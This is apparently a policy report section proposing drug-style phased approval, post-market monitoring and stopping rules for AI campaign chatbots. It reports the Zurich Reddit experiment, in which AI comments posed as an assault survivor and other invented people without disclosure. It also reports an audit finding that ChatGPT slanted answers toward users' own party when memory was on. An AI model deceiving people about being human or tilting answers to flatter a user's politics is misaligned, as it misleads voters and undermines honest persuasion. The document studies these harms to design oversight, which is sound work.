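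Strict limits on deception make sense everywhere, since honest campaigns lose little from them. The case for a strict limit on honest persuasion is strongest when one campaign can reach a large share of a national electorate. In small elections, a threshold based on the share of voters reached can be unfair. A council candidate who chats with 200 of a ward's 1,000 voters faces the same threshold as a party that engages 20% of a whole country, although a one-point change in the ward's margin is only ten votes. A developer could exempt campaigns that hold fewer than, say, 1,000 conversations, provided it counts allied groups together so that a large campaign can't split into hundreds of small ones.

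## What would phased approval, as used for drugs, look like for political persuasion?

The most convincing evidence of how a campaign chatbot affects voters would come from a real election, but using an untested chatbot in one would be reckless. Drug regulators face the same problem, because nobody can learn how a drug affects people without giving it to some, so they require testing in phases. Each phase exposes more people than the last, and a drug moves on only if the earlier results justify the extra risk.

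### How a drug wins approval

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before it gives the drug to anyone in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops a trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risks or if the information they receive is misleading. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the usual phases:

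| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what other side effects appear? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and does it cause rare or delayed harm? | 25% to 30% |

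Multiplied together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. About 77 drop out before the largest trials begin, so most of the drugs that fail are never given to more than a few hundred people. According to the guide, a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell a drug.

The company also has to prove that its drug is safe and that it works. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces this rule through a series of disasters. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Officials could block a drug, but if they did nothing, the company could sell it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, later caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved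 it. In 1962, Congress amended the law to require the FDA's approval before any new drug went on sale, and to make companies supply "substantial evidence" that it worked.

That evidence has to concern a particular use. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian explains that a company must show that a drug works for the condition it will be marketed for. The FDA therefore approves the drug only for a stated condition, with a label that gives the dose. A developer could likewise permit one political use of a model within stated limits, without having to decide whether the model is safe for campaigning as a whole.

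### The same sequence for a campaign chatbot

Suppose a vendor wants to run a chatbot that answers voters' texts and argues for a candidate. The scheme below is illustrative.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Does the chatbot deceive people or give wrong voting information? | False claims and manipulative tactics in thousands of conversations | Any wrong polling date or place, or more false claims per conversation than the limit |
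| A panel of about 100 consenting adults | Does it behave the same way with people, and can a debriefing correct its errors? | Accuracy, tactics, distress, and beliefs before, after and following the debriefing | Serious distress, new forms of deception, or false beliefs that survive the debriefing |
| Trials with several thousand people | How does the effect change with length, repetition and personalisation? | Opinions and voting intentions at once and a month later, compared with a named baseline | An upper confidence limit above the threshold, or an effect still rising at the longest conversation tested |
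| A disclosed field trial in low-stakes contests | Do the survey results hold for voters? | Turnout in public records, reported votes, and complaints | A larger effect than the surveys predicted, or deception the earlier stages missed |
| Permission for one named use | Does the evidence cover what the client wants to do? | The results of all the earlier stages | A client, audience or number of conversations outside the tested range |

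The simulated conversations do the job of animal studies, and can catch a false polling date before any voter sees it.

The panel is too small to show that a chatbot is safe. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. With no cases among 100 people, the chatbot could still harm about 3% of its users. The panel is more useful for measuring the chatbot's accuracy. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues counted 37 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, 100 conversations would yield about 3,700.

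In the debriefing, researchers tell participants whom the chatbot was working for and which of its claims were false. They don't need to reverse every change of opinion, because someone persuaded by accurate arguments has nothing to correct. But if participants still believe the false claims afterward, the developer shouldn't expose thousands more people to them.

The larger trials correspond to finding the right dose, which for a chatbot is the length of each conversation and the number each voter has. Researchers can test personalisation at the same time by dividing people into four groups, with short or long conversations and with or without personal information, so that everyone counts towards both comparisons. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point effect of either length or personalisation would take about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in all. Detecting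 whether personalisation adds 2 points more in long conversations than in short ones would take four times as many, about 12,560. A control group with no persuasive message would add to both totals.

Even the bigger trial would be cheap by medical standards. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.39 per person for a paid survey site, so 12,560 conversations would cost about $30,000, plus staff and follow-up surveys.

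A second trial with new participants and different issues would make it less likely that a chatbot passes by luck. A chatbot exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial under the upper-limit rule, and about one chance in 1,600 of passing two. But requiring two trials would also fail more chatbots that are acceptable. A chatbot that would pass a single trial 80% of the time would pass both only 64% of the time.

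The field trial is the hardest to design, because low-stakes contests have few voters. Suppose a town holds an advisory referendum on library opening hours, and 600 voters agree to take part. Researchers randomly assign 200 of them to a chatbot that argues for longer hours, 200 to one that argues against, and 200 to one that only gives polling information. With about half of voters in favour, the researchers could reliably detect a gap between the two persuasive groups only if it were at least 14 percentage points. They would need about 25 such towns to detect a gap of 2.8 points.

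Because the chatbots argue both sides to equal numbers of voters, their effects should roughly cancel out in each town, but they may not cancel exactly. If one chatbot wins over 8% of its 200 voters and the other 4%, the margin moves by 16 votes, so the researchers should avoid contests likely to be that close.

Approval at the end of this process might cover one version of the chatbot, with fixed instructions, for use in state legislative races until the end of the year, with limits of ten messages per voter and 50,000 conversations per side. The developer would then have to monitor what happened.

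Researchers have already done much of the early work in this sequence. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people was about the size of a Phase 2 trial, and the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 participants, were far larger than a typical Phase 3. Political persuasion still lacks trials in real political contests and somebody with the power to stop a chatbot from advancing to the next phase.

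### The Zurich experiment

One team tested AI persuasion outside a survey, without telling the people involved. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to post AI-generated comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its persuasion test. The news site The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments. The researchers read the comments before posting them, to check for harmful content.

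Reddit users did not know they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the news site iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

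The forum's moderators, who ban undisclosed AI content, learned about the experiment only after it had ended. They told their users and complained to the university. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

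According to a draft of their findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. This is weak evidence of how persuasive an honest campaign chatbot would be. When a comment from an invented assault survivor changes someone's mind, the false testimony may be much of the reason. People also post on ChangeMyView because they are willing to hear the other side, so they are not typical voters.

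The university's ethics committee could not stop the study because its decisions were not legally binding. It had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The FDA can halt a drug trial for giving volunteers misleading information, and the Reddit users received no information at all. A phased scheme for persuasion needs a reviewer with similar power to halt a study.

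If a campaign will have to disclose that its chatbot is an AI and whom it works for, a trial with the same disclosures tests the product as voters will encounter it. Researchers sometimes defend secrecy because people behave differently when they know about an experiment, but that concern, though reasonable in general, is weak here. When researchers need to mislead people, they can recruit volunteers and debrief them immediately afterward, as Costello and colleagues did.

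Consent isn't enough, because people who never agreed to take part also have to live with the result of a vote. Researchers running a field trial should therefore publish their plan beforehand, tell both campaigns and the election office, and limit the number of conversations. A campaign can text a million people without an ethics committee, but a trial needs more safeguards because the chatbot's effects are still unknown, while those of an ordinary leaflet are fairly predictable.

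### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several authors have proposed drug-style approval for AI, though mostly with dangers other than political persuasion in mind. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, called for a US federal agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use. The agency could attach conditions to its approval. For example, it might approve a self-driving system only for motorways, with possible legal penalties for using it in town. Tutt answered the objection that it was too soon to regulate by arguing that algorithms develop so fast that "too soon" could quickly become "too late".

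The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommended requiring approval before a developer puts a general-purpose model on the market, and further approval for high-risk uses. Under such a system, a political campaign couldn't run a chatbot on a model approved for general release until the chatbot itself had been approved.

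The AI Now Institute is more sceptical of requiring approval for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, where a regulator can say what the product is for and test whether it works. This favours the scheme above, which tests a finished chatbot for one job. AI Now also cites an earlier proposal by Groth, Nitzberg and Russell, who wanted drug-style trials for algorithms partly to protect "the political health of society at large".

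*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regulator requiring a company to run tests, then using the results to decide what the company may do next. These two powers reinforce each other. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator probably sets a higher standard than they would, and they behave well because they will need approval for future products. If a developer ran persuasion trials on its own chatbot and then approved it, no independent body could veto the decision.

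Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for phased approval yet exist for the most advanced AI. Drug regulators can identify the product, know which companies make it, see when trials take place, and have established ways of measuring the main risks. All of these are harder with general-purpose AI. Persuasion is easier to measure than most AI risks because researchers can run large randomised experiments on it, but identifying the product is just as hard.

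#### Recent proposals and objections

The idea came close to becoming government policy in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned order on AI to FDA drug testing, according to the company SmarterX. The administration then retreated. The order President Trump signed in June states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes. The testing it sets up concerns cyberattacks. In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton renewed the call for FDA-style approval, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

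Medical regulators have been working on more specific schemes. A commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator recommended provisional "L-plate" approvals, named after the plates on learner drivers' cars (Mills, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, 2026). The maker of a medical AI would have to prove it is safe in actual use before getting full approval. In August, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It is considering whether some should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks (PYMNTS, *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

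The FDA's paper ranks generative AI medical devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this structure. The independence scale would suit political uses, which run from drafting speeches to autonomous outreach. The severity scale would need changing because it measures the harm from wrong outputs, and a campaign chatbot may have its greatest effect when everything it says is correct.

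Critics object most often to delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can withstand the wait while start-ups and universities can't. The first point has little force against an approval requirement limited to political persuasion, since doctors and programmers could use the model in the meantime. The second still matters, because if every campaign had to pay for its own trials, only rich ones would have chatbots. A developer could avoid this by testing a standard chatbot once and offering it to all candidates.

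The Cato Institute (2026) raises a more serious objection for politics, warning that officials could use approval powers to punish companies they dislike and that the risk is especially high for tools that produce speech. A government that decided which campaign chatbots could operate would have a stake in the decision. Published stopping rules would limit its freedom to favour one side but not remove it, because someone would still have to judge whether a trial was good enough.

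### A product that keeps changing

A tablet made next year should contain the same drug as the one in the trial, but a chatbot may change within a month. An update can make a model more persuasive without changing its name, as happened with GPT-4o, and a vendor can alter a chatbot's behaviour in minutes by rewriting its instructions. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes also make it hard to combine evidence, because the thousandth user may not have used the same product as the first.

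The best answer is to approve and freeze the whole product, meaning a specific version of the model, its instructions, and any software that chooses among its replies. A campaign would lose some quality by staying with last year's version, but it would know what it was getting. For small updates, the developer could specify in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA already accepts plans of this kind for medical devices that use AI. A new list of the candidate's policies might need only an accuracy check, while a new model would have to repeat the larger trials.

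Even if the model is frozen, the developer may withdraw it before the field trial ends. The larger trials could finish within a few months, including a one-month follow-up, but the field trial has to wait for suitable elections. Provisional approval, similar to the L-plate for learner drivers in Britain, could help by allowing a small number of conversations until the field results arrive.

### Benefits and harms to different people

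A patient accepts a drug's side effects in the hope of getting better, but with a campaign chatbot, the voter bears the risk and the campaign gets the benefit. AI Now distinguishes more generally between the users of an AI system, who buy it, and its subjects, the people they use it on. This difference also changes what efficacy means, because a more effective drug is usually better for the patient, while a more persuasive chatbot is better for the campaign and possibly worse for everyone else.

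A developer could require evidence that voters benefit from talking to its chatbot. For instance, they might have to know more about both candidates after the conversation than people who had read a leaflet. That standard would be demanding, and no leaflet has to meet it, so it seems fairer to require only that the chatbot does no unacceptable harm. The rule would resemble the American drug law of 1938, which required evidence of safety, more than the law of 1962, which added evidence of benefit. The developer would still have to prove its case before anyone used the chatbot, as drug companies have had to since 1962.

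The harm can also reach people who never talk to the chatbot, because the winner of an election governs everyone. Trials that measure effects on individuals will miss this. Antibiotics are partly similar, since each prescription may help a patient but adds to resistance that endangers others. Doctors therefore limit total use, much as a developer can cap conversations. But the combined use of ten chatbots from ten developers could exceed the limit set for each one, and no single company could see it.

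The people affected could also have a say in the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that patient representatives take part in the FDA's approval process and suggests public panels or juries for AI. A jury of voters from different parties would be a better judge of whether a field trial was acceptable than the developer's staff.

### Opinions as a stand-in for votes

Drug researchers often can't wait to see whether patients live longer, so they measure a surrogate endpoint. This is an earlier result, such as whether a tumour shrinks, that should predict survival. Carpenter and Ezell report that in some fields regulators now approve most or all new drugs on surrogates. Marks, in *Automating FDA Regulation*, describes surrogate endpoints as lower-quality evidence and links them to a shift of scrutiny from before approval to after it.

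Opinion change is a poorly tested surrogate for votes. It may overstate the danger, since changes in opinion fade and loyal voters may agree with a chatbot but still vote for their party. It may also understate the danger if, as the petition experiments suggest, changing opinions and getting people to act are largely separate skills.

To test whether opinion change is a good surrogate for votes, researchers would have to run field trials with several chatbots that differ in persuasiveness. Suppose three chatbots moved opinions by 4, 8 and 12 points in surveys. If they moved reported votes by 1, 2 and 3 points, opinion change would be a useful guide, and later chatbots might not need a field trial. If they moved reported votes by 3, 1 and 2 points instead, surveys would be a poor way to decide which chatbot to allow. Researchers could not distinguish these cases by testing only one chatbot.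 Until such trials have been run, developers should cautiously assume that the whole effect on opinion carries over to votes, and measure turnout separately.

### Off-label use

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one condition, American doctors may prescribe it for others, a practice called off-label use. Some of the agency's critics see this as an argument for looser rules. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good, partly by comparing the approved market with off-label prescribing, which it treats as a relatively unregulated market. But off-label prescribing still has safeguards. A doctor has to write the prescription and may face a lawsuit if it goes wrong, and an insurer can refuse to pay.

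A campaign could get permission for a chatbot that explains a candidate's record, then change one line of the instructions so that it attacks the opponent or tells the other side's supporters that voting is pointless. Nobody whose job is to protect the voter, as a doctor's is to protect the patient, would have to agree to the change.

A developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can take over part of the doctor's role. It can lock the approved instructions, count conversations and cut off a client that breaks the terms. Tutt's legal penalties for off-label use would add a deterrent, at least against established vendors with something to lose. None of this works for an open-weight model, so approval for one named use would bind only those who chose to respect it. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model would be acceptable even if used by the least scrupulous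 campaign.

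## What would have to be monitored once political use is permitted?

A developer might approve a campaign chatbot after trials with a few thousand people, and the campaign might then use it to talk to hundreds of thousands. Rare faults, and faults that depend on how voters behave outside a study, would first appear during that wider use. Drug regulators have the same problem. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*, studies of several hundred to several thousand patients can't anticipate every side effect, so the agency keeps looking for harm after a drug goes on sale. This is called post-market surveillance, or pharmacovigilance.

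### How medicine finds harm that trials missed

Much of the evidence comes from people who suspect that a drug has hurt someone. American doctors and patients can report problems to the FDA voluntarily, and manufacturers have to. The FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* defines an adverse event as any medical problem that follows treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse reaction is one that the drug did cause. To tell the difference, staff remove duplicate reports, check that each patient really had the reported illness, and look for signs that the drug was responsible. For certain drugs, they screen the reports every week for three years after approval, according to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*.

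Reports help little when nobody suspects the drug, so the FDA also searches insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people to see whether an illness is unusually common among those taking a medicine. If it finds a problem, it can change the drug's label, warn the public, make the company run another study, or restrict who may prescribe or dispense the drug. It rarely asks the company to withdraw the drug.

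Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how slow all this can be. The FDA approved it in 1999. In June 2000 the agency received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the researchers suggested naproxen had protected people's hearts. The label carried a warning from April 2002. A placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger in September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

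Voluntary reports gave almost no warning that the painkiller rofecoxib was linked to heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that these heart attacks did not stand out in the World Health Organization's database of reports until the last quarter of 2004. About 93% of the 2,422 reported heart attacks had happened before the drug was withdrawn, but people reported them only after the risk became public. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug.

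Health records would have given an earlier warning. In European records covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association by the third quarter of 2000, although their method did not adjust for other differences between patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) addressed that problem by testing whether British patients were more likely to have been taking rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than the same patients were in earlier months. The association was visible within two years of the drug's launch. A regulator in 2000 would have had a harder job, because both teams knew which drug and which illness to examine.

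### Adverse events in persuasion

A campaign chatbot needs its own list of events to record. As in drug monitoring, an event should count whether or not it caused harm. If a chatbot gives a wrong polling date, the developer needs to know, even if the voter checked the date elsewhere and voted anyway.

| Event | Example | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The chatbot says an opponent voted to cut pensions when she voted against it | Anyone who checks the conversation against the record |
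| Undisclosed automation | It says it is a volunteer called Dave | Someone who knows the account is automated |
| Discouraging people from voting | It tells the other side's supporters that the race is already decided | Anyone who reads the conversation |
| Unusually large opinion shift | Support rises by 12 points when the trials predicted 4 | Only someone with a comparison group |
| Targeting vulnerable people | It sends the most messages to people who mention memory problems | Someone who can compare many conversations |

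Unlike the other events, a large opinion shift may occur even though the chatbot has done nothing wrong. The candidate may have a popular policy that few people had heard of. The developer should respond by reading more conversations and checking whether the chatbot is still within its threshold.

Monitoring would be difficult mainly because persuaded voters have no symptom to report. People who had heart attacks while taking rofecoxib knew they were ill, but voters who change their minds because of a false claim usually believe they have learned something. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very poor at telling when they had been misled. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of even serious drug reactions go unreported, and the share for misleading political conversations is probably higher.

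The complaints a developer receives will be a biased sample. Many will come from people who already disliked the candidate, and some from the opposing campaign. A news story about the chatbot could also prompt hundreds of complaints about old conversations, as publicity did with reports about the drug rofecoxib. Complaints can help a developer decide where to look, but estimating how often something goes wrong requires other methods.

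### Reading the conversations

A developer that hosts a chatbot can log every conversation, along with the model's version and instructions. Auditors can check a random sample. If one conversation in 500 contains a wrong polling place, a sample of 1,500 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation. Software can search the whole log for more dangerous errors, for example by comparing every date the chatbot gave with the official one.

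The auditors should come from outside the company. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from lawsuits against Merck showed that data had been manipulated to play down rofecoxib's risks, and a published article on one Merck trial left out some of the deaths. An AI developer and the vendor that sold the chatbot to the campaign have a similar interest in a clean record.

This method intrudes on voters' privacy more than any of the others. People may tell a chatbot about their debts, an illness or a relative's immigration status, as well as how they plan to vote. A log that links those messages to a phone number is a political file on a named person, which a hacker or a hostile government might want. The developer can remove names and numbers before auditors see anything, and require them to work on its own computers. But it can't delete the phone numbers immediately, because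 it would need them to send corrections to people who were given a wrong polling date. It could store the numbers separately and destroy them soon after the election.

### Auditing through users' own accounts

Outsiders can also test a chatbot without access to the company's logs. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT by Princeton University researchers just before the US midterm elections. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension put the same political questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

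The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations changed its political answers. Each person's account was used to ask every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, the researchers measured this ordinary variation by comparing the two answers given under each setting. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale without being told whether memory had been on.

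With memory on, ChatGPT's answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. Some answers changed by more than the average. One Michigan Democrat got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on.

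Two in 576 is about 0.35%, so a million such questions would produce around 3,500 recommendations. But with only two cases, the true figure could plausibly be a few hundred or more than 12,000, and the results are preliminary.

An audit like this detects changes in what a product tells different people. A developer's ordinary tests could easily miss them because a test account has no conversation history. But the Princeton researchers measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers, not the effect on readers. A Democrat who gets a slightly more Democratic answer may become more committed or may not change at all. Their figure of 0.10 standard deviations therefore can't be compared with the opinion shifts in persuasion experiments or checked against a persuasion threshold.

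The privacy risk was low because everyone had agreed to take part. Participants read each answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed further sensitive details. However, the results could be less accurate because people may hide passages that show what ChatGPT knew about them, and those willing to install the extension may not be typical users.

### Holding some voters back

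A developer needs a comparison group to measure persuasion during a real campaign. If as few people reply as in Wisconsin, leaving a random group of voters uncontacted won't reveal the effect. The developer should instead give some of the people who reply a chatbot that offers only polling information.

Suppose 50,000 people reply and the developer withholds the chatbot from 5,000 of them at random. The developer could use public records to estimate the chatbot's effect on turnout to within about 1.5 percentage points. If a fifth of each group answered a survey about candidate choice, the margin of error for that effect would be about 3.3 points, and the estimate could still be wrong if persuaded voters were more willing to answer than others.

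Campaigns would dislike holding people back from the chatbot because it could lose them votes. If the chatbot would have won over 4% of 5,000 people held back, the campaign loses 200 votes. The rule is fairer if both sides have to hold back the same share. Voters would lose some privacy, because someone has to match their phone numbers to turnout records and ask whom they voted for. An independent research team could do the matching, delete the names, and give the developer and the campaigns only the totals.

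### Testing again after updates

A developer should also repeat its persuasion test whenever the chatbot changes. Google may run its early-warning tests more often if its models improve faster than expected, and it uses post-market monitoring when assessing those models, but it leaves itself a lot of discretion. A campaign chatbot needs a fixed trigger for retesting, and the Princeton audit suggests that it should include changes to memory as well as new models and instructions.

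If researchers ask for people's opinions before and after the conversations, these tests need only about 250 people per version to detect a 3-point difference, on the assumptions used earlier. At the $2.39 per person that Chen and colleagues estimated, the conversations for two versions would cost about $1,200. The tests pose little risk to privacy because the participants are paid volunteers, though a company that used the same panel for years would build up a detailed record of its members' politics.

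### Public archives and incident reports

A public archive would let opponents, journalists and researchers see what a campaign is sending. It could contain the opening texts, the chatbot's instructions, its list of approved facts, and a description of the voters it contacts. None of this would expose individual voters unless the groups described were very small.

Publishing the conversations themselves would be much riskier. Even with names removed, neighbours could identify the only vet in a village who complains about the price of insulin. The archive could instead contain conversations in which testers pose as voters, at unannounced times and through ordinary phone numbers. These tests would catch many false claims and undisclosed bots, but they would miss anything the chatbot says only to people with a particular history.

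Incident reports cover problems that somebody has already noticed. Vendors and developers can see faults that voters can't, so they should have to file these reports, as drug companies do. Because a report may contain a voter's name and messages, a persuasion database could follow the FDA, which publishes basic data from its adverse event reports but keeps the written descriptions private. The database could publish the type of fault, the chatbot version and the number of people affected, and show the conversations only to investigators.

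### What a developer can see

OpenAI already monitors its products for political misuse, mostly for covert propaganda. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that the company banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign.

Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists. About a dozen news sites published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

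OpenAI could see things that outsiders could not, because the operators also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but it saw only part of each campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian group use its models to create campaign content. The research centre's local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote much of the published material themselves. An operator can also use another company's model for part of the work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, or run an open-weight model, whose use no developer can monitor.

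OpenAI also can't tell whether anybody changed their mind. It rates campaigns on a six-level scale by how far their material spreads, and put the Russian one at level five, the highest rating it has given so far. The scale doesn't measure what readers believed afterwards. OpenAI warned that the operators' own reports of success were unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

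Detection can also take a long time. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. OpenAI may have spotted the accounts before disclosing them, but many election campaigns last less than 15 months.

A licensed campaign chatbot would be easier to monitor than a covert operation. The developer would know the client, the instructions and the number of conversations, and could make access to the logs a condition of use. OpenAI's reports still help show the limits of that monitoring, since a campaign that wanted to deceive voters could do its most deceptive work elsewhere.

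### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory. It treats AI systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, except those whose output never reaches voters directly, such as software that organises a campaign's schedule. The company that provides a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

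The EU has postponed the rules for these systems. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026; the European Commission's *AI Act*; and Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful AI manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
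| 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, with fines possible a year later |
| 2 August 2026 | People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | Monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence voters |

France is due to elect a president in April 2027, so that campaign will be over before the last of these duties begins.

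The Act's definition of a serious incident also fits persuasion badly. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot that kept people from voting by giving them a false date might qualify as a breach of those rules, but one that moved opinion three times as far as expected with honest arguments almost certainly would not. The deadline is also a problem, because a company that discovered the day before a vote that its chatbot was giving out a false polling date could report it two weeks later and still be on time.

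### Rules for stopping

Monitoring achieves little unless someone has to act on the results. With rofecoxib, 22 months passed between the first worrying trial and the label warning, and more than four years before the withdrawal. That is longer than an American presidential term. A campaign chatbot needs rules that set out, before it starts, who will act on what evidence and how soon. These are illustrative:

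| Evidence | Who acts | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed false polling date or place | Developer | Replace the answer with official information and text a correction to everyone who received it | The same day |
| One confirmed attempt to discourage voting or pass as human | Developer | Pause the chatbot, keep the logs and tell the election office | The same day |
| Too many false claims in a random sample | Outside auditors | Pause the chatbot until it passes a new test | 48 hours |
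| Signs that it targets vulnerable people | Outside auditors | Stop contact with that group while they investigate | 48 hours |
| A larger opinion shift than the threshold allows | An independent panel | Lower the limit on conversations or end the permission | One week |

A single wrong polling date justifies action because anyone can check it and the developer can correct it without harming anyone's legitimate interests. Evidence about opinions builds up much more slowly. Suppose the 50,000 replies in the earlier example arrive evenly over ten weeks. The survey's margin of error would be about 10 points either way after one week and still nearly 5 after five weeks.

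Checking every week also creates false alarms. Even if a chatbot's true effect were exactly what the trials had predicted, ten weekly tests at the usual 5% standard would wrongly find a difference at least once about 19% of the time. Medical researchers who check a trial repeatedly use a stricter standard for each check. Here, a standard of about 1% would keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, but it would also make real problems harder to detect. In most campaigns, people will have voted before a survey can detect that a chatbot is modestly over its threshold. The developer therefore has to limit the number of conversations in advance and use live monitoring mainly to catch deception and very large effects.

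Stopping a chatbot can also affect the election result. If the developer switches off one candidate's chatbot five days before the vote because of a complaint that turns out to be false, it has helped the other candidate. Pausing both sides' chatbots whenever one breaks a rule would be worse, since the campaign with the weaker chatbot could break a rule on purpose to get the stronger one switched off. When a claim about policy is disputed, the developer would do better to give the chatbot a fixed answer with a source and keep it running while auditors investigate.

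Checks should be more frequent in the last weeks of a campaign. Many American states let people vote early or by post, so some voters will have already voted when a correction arrives, even if it arrives well before election day. Weekly reviews may be enough in the summer, but auditors should read a fresh sample every day once the first ballots go out.

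## Who should set the threshold, and can it be enforced?

Rules for approving and stopping campaign chatbots work only if someone has the authority to write them and the means to make campaigns obey. A single developer, an association of developers, an independent auditor or a government regulator could take on this role, but each has a reason to set the threshold too high or too low.

| Who decides | What it knows | Gain from a lax line | Gain from a strict line | Possible abuse |
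|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its instructions and its logs | More customers and faster releases | Fewer scandals | Refusing candidates who want to regulate it |
| Industry body | Test results from several companies | Its members keep selling | Small competitors can't afford the tests | Shutting out newcomers |
| Independent auditor | How to run a good experiment | Repeat business from developers | More testing to sell | Going easy on a client |
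| Government regulator | Election law, and whatever it can compel every developer to reveal | The ruling party keeps a tool it uses well | Challengers lose a tool they need | Weakening the opposition |

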